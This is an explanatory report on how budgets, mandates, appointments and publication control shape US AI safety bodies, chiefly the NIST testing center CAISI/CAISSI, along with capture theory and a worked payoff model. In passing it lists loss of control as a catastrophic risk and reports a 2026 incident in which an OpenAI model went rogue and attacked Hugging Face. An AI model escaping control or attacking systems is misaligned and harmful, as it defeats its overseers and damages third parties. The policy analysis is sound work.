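# Political and Budget Pressure on AI Safety Regulators

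## How budgets and mandates steer a regulator

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes mass casualties or very large damage. The usual examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a model that carries out cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and a system that escapes the control of the people running it. The worry centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. A body that works to prevent such a disaster has trouble justifying its budget because the disaster has not yet happened, and it has no yearly count of deaths to cite as a road-safety agency does.

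Governments have set up two kinds of bodies to deal with this risk. A safety regulator has legal power to make AI companies meet safety duties. It can take enforcement action, which means any formal step against a company, from requesting information to imposing a fine or removing a product from the market. A testing institute evaluates models and reports its findings, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The politicians who fund these bodies also want the AI industry to grow fast, and they often ask for "safe innovation", meaning making AI safe without slowing the industry down.

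| Body | Part of | Powers over AI companies | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | None; tests models by voluntary agreement | Federal budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; tests models by voluntary agreement | The department's budget |
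| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine companies and restrict a model | EU budget |
| New York's AI office | State Department of Financial Services | Registers large developers and collects their safety filings; the state attorney general can sue for fines | Charges on large developers |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No parent department; the President can remove its members | Can write rules, bring cases in-house and sue | Yearly grant from Congress, partly offset by merger filing fees |

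CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests unreleased models with the companies' permission, as under the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that it announced in May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A testing institute has no fines to drop or lawsuits to settle leniently, so if a minister pressures one, the effect shows in which models it tests and what it publishes about them. The companies also have some leverage, since they can stop cooperating.

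### The levers

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law or a minister gives to a body, and its wording is the easiest thing to change. If the mission rests on a minister's statement, changing it doesn't require a vote. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the old institute into CAISI, the Commerce Department published his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Under the current mission, which appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center is industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It evaluates models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and it also represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This comes close to a dual mandate, which combines a duty to promote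 an industry with a duty to police it, although CAISI has no policing powers. The mission does not name loss of human control as a risk. The words "such as" leave room for it, but a researcher who wants to spend six months on it has to justify the choice in a way that a colleague working on cyberattacks does not.

A legislature can steer a regulator gradually through its appropriation, the sum it grants the agency for a set period, usually a year in the United States. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A legislature can also attach conditions, such as forbidding the agency to spend money on a particular rule. A budget cut can influence the agency's work without mentioning any rule or company, because it leaves fewer people able to read a technical safety file, and the agency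 then takes on fewer or easier disputes. Fee funding, in which the regulator is funded by charges on the companies it oversees, makes the agency less dependent on the yearly vote, but its income then depends on the industry's health.

Politicians can influence a regulator by appointing and dismissing its leaders. The leaders of some US agencies used to have removal protection, which meant the President could dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for FTC commissioners by six votes to three, overruling a 1935 precedent. On the same day, it upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions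 like the FTC at will. This power matters even when no President uses it, because a commissioner who can lose the job over a case will think about that before opening one. Vacancies also affect an agency. CAISI's director lost the post within days of taking it in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.

Reporting lines determine who sees a finding first and who can ask for changes. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and the arrangement could have both effects.

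Control over publication may be the most important way to steer a testing institute, since public reports are its main way of affecting anyone outside government. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and added that the center would probably go on testing models internally. The pause did not cover everything, as NIST has since posted draft guidance from the center and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August.

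Changing the law is the slowest way to steer a regulator, but its effects last longest. A new statute can move a body, abolish it or take away its powers. Congress can also use preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law or policy, to leave a state regulator with nothing to enforce without changing its budget or staff. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee would take a smaller first step, letting the Commerce Secretary study whether CAISI should move within the department or become a separate agency. Law can also protect an agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that even after the June ruling, Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority, before it acts. Such rules would make it harder for one party to control a commission, but also harder for the commission to act at all.

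### Capture and political control

The best-known explanation of why regulators go easy on an industry comes from the economist George Stigler. "As a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry," wrote Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, and the industry then has it run mainly for its own benefit. Later writers call this regulatory capture: a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. (Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

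Industries influence regulation through elections. A favorable rule is worth a great deal to an industry and costs each voter very little, so only the industry studies the question. A politician who refuses ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more obliging, and cannot win on the votes of people who mildly object to what each industry wants. Parties therefore supply favorable rules in exchange for votes and resources. Stigler concluded that preaching to commissioners is useless and that only a change in an agency's political support will change the agency.

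Stigler's evidence was weaker than this suggests. In one test, he compared truck weight limits across American states in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads made long hauls and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler admitted that the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, were "not robust". A later appraisal in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the theory, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes: a safety rule can do good on balance and still favor large firms, because they can handle the paperwork and small rivals can't.

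A captured AI regulator may be strict, because strict safety rules can keep newcomers out, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to ask the state for that. In June 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. This could reflect a sincere wish for better testing or an established company's interest in an official process that its smaller competitors would struggle with. The request alone isn't enough to determine which.

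Political scientists instead treat the politician as the one in charge, whether or not industry is involved. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, asked how elected officials control agencies when they have little time to watch them. They described two methods. Oversight means monitoring an agency and then rewarding or punishing it. Administrative procedures are rules, set in advance, about whom the agency must consult, what it must prove and who can challenge it in court.

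Politicians can oversee an agency with less effort if others watch it for them. In a follow-up article, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained how politicians rely on "fire alarms": the groups that a law affects complain when the agency strays, and only then do politicians step in. For AI, this system probably favors the companies, because their lobbyists can complain the day a regulator's letter arrives, while the possible victims of a future catastrophe don't know that they would be among those harmed.

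The follow-up article also explains why Congress often can't undo what an agency has done. Its diagrams use two dimensions, but invented numbers on a single scale show the logic. On this scale, 0 is no AI safety enforcement and 10 is the strictest. The President wants 2, the Senate 5 and the House 7. An existing law reflects a deal at 5, but the President's appointees run the agency at 3. Both chambers would like to return to 5, but the President prefers 3 and vetoes the bill. (The example ignores veto overrides.) If the agency instead goes below the President's preferred level, to 1, all three want more enforcement and a new law can pass. But the President likes 3 only as much as 1, since each is one step from 2, and will sign nothing above 3. In both cases Congress can't restore the deal at 5, although nobody's preferences have changed.

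In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), the same three scholars, writing as McNollgast, called this political drift and distinguished it from agency drift, in which the officials themselves depart from the law's purpose. Political drift requires an elected official with enough power over the agency to pull it away from what the enacting coalition agreed. This is the kind of drift at issue when a White House or a minister presses an AI safety body. Appointments are an effective means of pressure because one person controls them. Appropriations lapse, so a chamber that wants to shrink an agency can refuse to renew its money, whereas changing the agency's mandate requires a new law.

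Legislators who expect political drift can try to guard against it. McNollgast argued that New Deal Democrats did so in 1946, when they accepted procedural limits on agencies that they had resisted for years. In this account, they expected to lose the presidency and wanted to "hard wire" their policies. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined how well such procedures work by studying a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays to doctors. The theory implied that the consultation process would favor the doctors whom the reform was supposed to help, but the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money. Statistical studies of the FTC have tried to determine whether legislators control agencies through budgets and committees.

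### The case for political direction

Many lawyers and economists think that elected politicians ought to direct agencies, so they see some political pressure as proper. Elena Kagan, in *Presidential Administration* (2001), argued that presidential control makes agencies more accountable and more effective, and that it can serve stricter regulation as well as looser. In June 2026, a Supreme Court majority went further and held that the Constitution requires such control over officials who wield executive power. Kagan, by then a justice, joined the dissent. That vote is compatible with her article, which was mostly about how to read statutes in which Congress had left the question of presidential control open, whereas the ruling took away much of Congress's power to limit that control.

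A 1982 letter in the AEI Journal on Government and Society makes the democratic argument well. Experts can calculate what each degree of hazard reduction would cost, the writer argued, but officeholders whom voters can punish should decide how much society pays for it.

Caution can also do harm. If a regulator holds back a useful drug for two years, some patients die who would have lived, but hardly anyone blames the regulator because nobody can name those patients, whereas approving a harmful drug leads to hearings. Officials left to themselves may therefore lean toward delay, and a politician who pushes the other way may be correcting a bias. The same could hold for AI models that speed up medical research or find flaws in software before criminals do. Caution can also reduce wealth. Conversable Economist gives the example of the 2010 US banking rules, whose compliance costs led many smaller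 banks to leave the market. The loss from delaying a frontier AI model is very hard to estimate, since the model's benefits are about as speculative as the disasters it might cause.

How far this case applies depends on openness. The 1982 letter called for officeholders to make these choices "openly", and Kagan's accountability argument also depends on voters being able to see who decided what. A minister who announces and defends a looser mandate meets that standard, but an informal reporting line and an unexplained halt to public reports do not. The exception is when security justifies the silence, as it may for models that can help in cyberattacks.

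### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how pressure can change a regulator's choices without anybody giving an order. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a regulator takes an action only if

pB − c − qL > 0

where p is the chance that the action succeeds, B the benefit if it does, c the cost in staff and money, q the chance that politicians retaliate, and L the loss to the agency if they do.

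A fine against a large AI company might have p = 0.6, B = 10, c = 2 and L = 15. If the chance of retaliation (q) is 0.1, the regulator's expected payoff, pB − c − qL, is 6 − 2 − 1.5 = +2.5, and it goes ahead. If q is 0.4, the payoff is 6 − 2 − 6 = −2, and the regulator drops the case even though the company's conduct is the same. A request for information achieves less (B = 3), but it nearly always works (p = 0.9), costs little (c = 0.5) and rarely provokes retaliation (q = 0.05). With the same L, its payoff is 2.7 − 0.5 − 0.75 = +1.45, so the regulator still sends the request.

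The fine stops being worthwhile once q passes about 0.27. But a regulator with staff for only one of the two actions switches to the letter at about 0.17, where the fine's value falls below 1.45. As pressure rises, such a regulator therefore softens its action well before it stops acting. The chance of retaliation also differs between companies, so a regulator that reasons this way will tend to pick targets without powerful allies, such as foreign companies.

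If q stays at 0.1 but a budget cut shrinks the legal team and lowers its chance of winning to 0.3, the fine is worth 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the regulator drops it, just as it would under a threat. The formula scores doing nothing as zero, although an agency that ignored a danger would suffer badly after a disaster. Fear of this may have little influence when disasters are rare or have never happened.

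### Telling pressure from other causes

An outsider can see that a regulator issued no fine or published no report, but not why. Pressure is a more likely explanation if the change came soon after a threat, a dismissal or a budget vote, and nothing else happened around then. CAISI paused its reports within about a week of the executive order, but officials were also worried that month about models helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the timing alone doesn't show that pressure caused the pause. Checking the timing also misses cases where an agency never opens an investigation because it expects retaliation.

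When dates don't explain an agency's silence, comparing it with a similar body can help. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute study many of the same companies' models. If the British institute publishes findings on a model and CAISI does not, the danger of releasing the information is a less convincing reason for CAISI's silence. The comparison is imperfect because the two have different missions and one has eight times the other's funding.

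Documents and testimony can settle what other evidence only suggests. A written instruction is the strongest evidence, followed by a named official's sworn account. Unnamed sources are considerably weaker. The reports of CAISI's publication pause and of its informal communication with the White House both rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the center.

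CAISI went on publishing assessments of Chinese models after the directive, as a regulator avoiding conflict with powerful domestic allies would. But the center's mission also tells it to assess "adversary" systems, and it needed no company's permission to test one of the Chinese models, GLM-5.2, because the developer had released the weights openly. Neither of these facts explains why reports on American models stopped, which members of Congress began asking about in August. If the center kept testing those models internally, as the Journal's sources expected, then it still had access and staff, and the likeliest cause is the instruction not to publish. Whether officials gave that instruction to protect secrets or to protect companies is harder to establish without the documents.

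## The US testing center: its mission and its money

The center whose reports on American models stopped in June 2026 has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it within NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress did not establish it by law, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick was able to change its tasks with a press release in June 2025.

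### From safety institute to innovation center

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI safety and trust | Innovation in commercial AI, and national security |
| Testing | The most advanced models, for emerging risks and known impacts | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems; voluntary industry standards |
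| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Absent |
| Industry | A partner, alongside academia and civil society | The center is its "primary point of contact" in government |
| Foreign models | Absent | Their capabilities, adoption and backdoors, and foreign influence through them |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with allied institutes | Guarding against their "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology |

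The Commerce Department's 2025 statement uses the word "safety" only as part of the old name. The center's working methods changed much less. It stayed inside NIST and still tests models by voluntary agreement, as the institute had done since Anthropic and OpenAI signed up in August 2024. Lutnick's list covers the main catastrophic risks except loss of control. The work on authenticating AI-generated content and on existing harms disappeared, but it had little to do with catastrophic risk.

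Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and he promised to free innovators from the institute's standards. Those standards were never binding, so the promise didn't change any company's legal duties, but the staff probably learned from it whose complaints the secretary would take seriously.

The new role as industry's contact point could help or hurt testing. A company is more willing to share an unreleased model with an office that is useful to it in other ways, but the office also has a reason to avoid embarrassing companies it deals with every week. The duty to resist foreign regulation is also awkward, because the center may have to argue abroad against compulsory versions of the tests it runs at home.

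The focus on "demonstrable" risks is awkward for a testing institute, because much of its job is to demonstrate risks. The difficulty has eased since 2025, because researchers at the center who want to work on loss of control can now cite an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this a "loss of control" at a House hearing.

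### The Action Plan and the turn to Chinese models

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the center many more jobs. IFP, a Washington think tank, sorted these and Lutnick's tasks into four groups: bringing frontier AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the field and running tests, and sharing the findings with industry and international standards bodies. The jobs range from small ones, such as AI hackathons, to open research problems, such as finding hidden backdoors in foreign models. IFP points out that the plan says "should" rather than "shall", so agencies have no legal duty to follow it. The plan also could not provide any money, since only Congress can appropriate it.

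The plan also calls for the center to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of how closely they follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. It calls for evaluations of national security risks in frontier models generally, in partnership with the developers, but does not mention publishing them.

The focus of the published reports has also shifted from American models toward Chinese ones. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The renamed center's main report of 2025, published in September, examined three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them with four American models. In 2026 the center published material on two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

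This is a small sample, but the turn began about nine months before officials told the center to pause its reports, so the pause can't fully explain it. Lutnick's text and the Action Plan had already made Chinese models a priority. The center also kept testing American models, though the public learns less about the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said the center was still testing frontier models, as it had since the Biden years.

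Chinese models are worth testing because many have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and a developer can't recall a dangerous one after release. But American models are generally some months ahead, so a new dangerous capability will probably appear in one of them first. Reports that concentrate on Chinese models will tend to describe dangers that American companies, and perhaps the center's own staff, already knew about.

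### "Super Intelligence"

The center got its third name because of an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI. It followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order covers agencies' websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. No statute fixed the center's name, so it became CAISSI. NIST revised its general web page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order.

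This renaming changed neither the center's tasks, which stayed as Lutnick had written them, nor the legal meaning of the term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order borrows the existing definition of AI in US law. That definition arguably covers an email spam filter, since it describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set.

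The new label is a problem because "superintelligence" already had a meaning in the industry, where it usually refers to a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. If the center ever has to warn that a model is nearing that point, it will have to use a vocabulary in which the term covers all AI. The center's draft guidance from November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, already uses the new label for a narrower subject, measuring how much a model helps people carry out a task.

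Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". Giella found that officials have mostly complied, although pages at the State and Energy departments still mix the two terms. Their compliance is weak evidence of how NIST's scientists would respond to pressure over a test result, because the scientists risk very little by adopting a new label but would lose their reputations by changing a finding.

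### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Sources disagree about the center's budget because some include a loan. Congress provided $10 million for fiscal 2026, the year that ended on September 30, 2026, and the same amount in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also got a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. IFP and Transformer spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million a year and brings the annual total to $15 million.

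Comparisons depend on which funding figure is used. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding, while ABC News put the ratio at eight to one. Most of the difference comes from whether the loan is counted.

The $15 million loan is older than both CAISI and the Action Plan, and IFP notes that its official purpose was narrower. It was meant for testing models and developing good practice so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. The loan also may not have been paid in two equal halves. NIST's accounts show $4.3 million arriving in fiscal 2025 for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and no such transfer in the 2026 column. If that money was part of the loan, the payments were uneven.

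If the loan has now run out, the center's money fell by about a third in October 2026 without anyone voting for a cut.

The center could receive less than the $10 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement that Congress attached to the 2026 law. The statement gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of AI money for the center.

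### The budget around the center

The center is funded from NIST's laboratory budget, and NIST has had two turbulent years. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the agency by $325 million from its 2025 level. MeriTalk reported that the stated reason, which was unrelated to AI, was that NIST had paid for curricula with a "radical climate agenda". Congress refused and gave NIST $1.847 billion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents figures that are less favorable than the apparent 60 percent increase.

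| Budget | The center | NIST total | NIST without earmarks | NIST laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $10m | $1,157m | $1,157m | $857m |
| 2026, enacted | up to $10m | $1,847m | $1,184m | $844m |
| 2027, President's request | $27m | $854m | $854m | $729m |
| 2027, House markup | – | $1,300m | $1,025m | $725m |
| 2027, Senate committee | – | $1,100m | – | – |

(A dash marks a figure missing from the published summaries. The laboratory column also leaves out earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects.)

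Nearly all of the 2026 increase in NIST's budget went to earmarks, and its laboratories received slightly less than the year before. The earmarks also make the administration's proposed cut for 2027 look larger. The cut is 54 percent of NIST's total budget, but 28 percent if earmarks are excluded.

Inside that shrinking request, the center did very well. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, artificial intelligence is the only program with an increase, and all of the $16 million goes to the center. Quantum research would lose 32 percent and biotechnology 35 percent. (The $27 million total appears as $28 million in Gates and Szakal's slides, apparently because they include about $1 million of inflation adjustments for NIST's whole AI program.)

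Under the submission, $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That phrase closely follows the Action Plan heading under which the request for reports on Chinese models appears. The administration therefore wanted a bigger center, with about a third of the growth going to work with a political theme.

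The request would also pay for 34 new positions. Most of the scientists would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year, whereas IFP assumes $195,200 in its cost estimate and warns that senior researchers and team leaders need more. Funding the positions may therefore not be enough to fill them, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

NIST also set a target for the money. With the increase, the center would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. The administration sent Congress this plan in the spring of 2026, but by June its officials had told the center to stop publishing such reports for the time being.

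### Why the money hasn't arrived

Hardly anyone in Washington argues in public that the center should stay this small. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. OpenAI had called for a stronger center in June. The advocacy group ARI had earlier organized a letter asking for more NIST funding, and its signers included AI companies. This counts against the idea that the White House and the industry are keeping the center short of money to silence it.

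Support for a testing center from companies or the White House doesn't show that they want it to be independent. A company can benefit from a well-funded tester that works by voluntary agreement and reports in private, and a White House can pay for tests while keeping control of the results.

The budget process explains much of the delay. In the House markup, NIST's total is $446 million above the President's request, but its laboratories get about $4 million less than he requested. The extra money goes to earmarks and to a $175 million program the administration wanted to abolish, which helps small manufacturers. Small manufacturers and local projects have voters behind them in many districts, while a center that tests frontier models has almost none. George Stigler would have expected this result even if every member of Congress approved of the center.

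The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12, six weeks into fiscal 2027. The committee's summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the center. Agencies have been running on a stopgap law, which normally holds spending at the previous year's rate. The stopgap expires on December 11, and negotiators have not settled the final amounts, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

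The administration can fund the center without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 percent of the agency's main research account. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies can buy evaluations from the center. Officials may be wary of using the research account because of the "up to $10 million" wording. Still, if the administration considered the center urgent, it could probably have found a few million dollars for it by now.

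IFP estimates that the center would need $26 million a year for a basic version and $84 million for one that could do everything in the Action Plan. The basic version would run the core tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers on new American and foreign models, but skip many secondary tasks. These figures are too rough to use as a budget, because IFP based them partly on conversations with evaluation organizations, which have an interest in generous funding, and applied one salary to all staff for simplicity. By these estimates, the President's request of $27 million would roughly cover the basic version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the spring's jump in models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

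### Two attempts to write the center into law

Obernolte has worked on both of the main bills. He wrote the first, *The Great American AI Act*, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize up to $100 million for the center, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Its job would become close to a regulator's, as it would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

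The draft that offered the money would also have preempted many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought the preemption too broad. Transformer concluded that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The draft's sponsors began trying to pass its parts separately.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the center by law inside NIST and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, double the current appropriation and a fifth of the amount in the earlier draft.

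There are two compatible accounts of why the authorization ended up at $20 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million, calling the lower figure "insufficient", then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that stops a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he had a procedural obstacle in mind. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

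The most generous proposal failed even though the leaders of both parties in the room favored more money. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, a limit that might matter as much as the money.

Neither bill is law. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in the summer, and in July the smaller bill was awaiting further action after its committee vote. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027. Obernolte still expects the eventual figure to be close to $100 million a year.

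A law would make the center harder to abolish or rename, but it would also fix the center's current mission in place. The committee's summary, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, describes a center that evaluates risks to national and economic security "while supporting continued American leadership" in AI research. A future secretary who wanted the center to put safety first could not remove that second task just by announcing a change. The bill would not give the center power over companies. As far as the summary shows, it also would not protect the center's right to publish, so the administration could comply with the law and still withhold the reports on American models.

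### Whether to move it

The smaller bill calls for a study of moving the center, but only within the Commerce Department. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War Department (formerly Defense). The members worry that Commerce's mission of creating the conditions for economic growth could conflict with a tester's duty to report a danger. NIST's mission of promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness presents the same problem.

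Of the three, the Department of Energy has the best claim to the testing center. It has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and the national security expertise needed to test for weapons-related capabilities. But it also promotes AI. It recently announced a round of awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". The State Department promotes AI too, through a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" meant to strengthen the AI supply chain. Moving the center to either department would still leave it under an agency that promotes AI.

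Moving to a security department could also make the center more secretive. Under Lutnick's text, the center leads unclassified evaluations, which are the easiest for a government to publish. The Department of War would probably classify more of the work, and companies that let a standards laboratory test their models might hesitate to give the military the same access. A separate agency inside Commerce would avoid these problems, but it would have to build its own legal, hiring and purchasing offices, which is hard on $20 million a year.

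## The US testing center: its directors, its reports and its part in model decisions

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He held the job for four days. Anthropic was then in a public fight with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

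Officially, Commerce decided to replace Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and said only that it wanted to go in a different direction. Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported that Burns had to leave because the White House realized Burns had worked for Anthropic.

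Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but the Post's explains more. Anthropic was Burns's most recent employer, so whoever hired Burns at Commerce surely knew that, and an objection that arose days later probably came from outside the department. There was a reasonable argument for the removal, since a director fresh from Anthropic would be testing a former employer and its rivals. Commerce's statement didn't make that argument, and recusal could have solved much of the problem. The removal also makes hiring harder, because few people outside the AI companies know how to test frontier models, and candidates now have to wonder whether their old employer is in favor.

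### The deleted announcement

On May 5 the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, NIST disclosed that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often handed over versions with reduced safeguards or none. The page stayed online for about three days. On May 11 a Reuters reporter found an error message in its place, and later a redirect to the center's home page. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that neither Commerce nor the White House immediately responded to questions.

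The only explanation is a Washington Post report, recounted in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), that attributed the deletion to "sensitivity" at the White House. None of these accounts names the person who ordered the deletion.

Officials were fighting that week over who should test AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role, which set national security aides against Commerce. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, had proposed a new testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. A third group of aides argued that any regulation would slow American companies down, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Three new agreements strengthened Commerce's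 claim to the testing role, so its opponents had a reason to want the announcement removed, though the agreements themselves seem to still be in place.

### The order of June 2

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the infighting delayed a planned executive order for weeks. The version that Trump signed on June 2 mostly favored the security agencies. Its text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a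 model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Gizmodo.

The three agencies must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who takes part through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the center and covers only cyber capabilities. The center also tests for biological and chemical dangers, which Uren points out are not the NSA's specialty.

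The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations to fund the new process, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it now had to create. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

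Under one clause, which became important within ten days, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing of new AI models. The clause doesn't stop officials from using other laws to require a license.

### Secrecy and its critics

Cairncross was one of the officials who told the center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gizmodo. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that numerous agencies contribute to the President's AI agenda. The Journal also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

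The order does not require the pause. It classifies the new cyber tests but still allows their results to be shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the center's own reports are separate from those tests.

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into banking software could help attackers decide which model to steal and which safeguards to attack first. Companies that give the center models without safeguards may share less if they expect it to publish the results. The center's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and publishing a score from one of those tests could reveal something about the secret material behind it.

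These arguments are better reasons to leave details out of a report than to publish no report. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and give the company time to fix it before they publish, and the center could do the same. The government already publishes safety test results in other fields. ABC News gives the example of the federal road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public.

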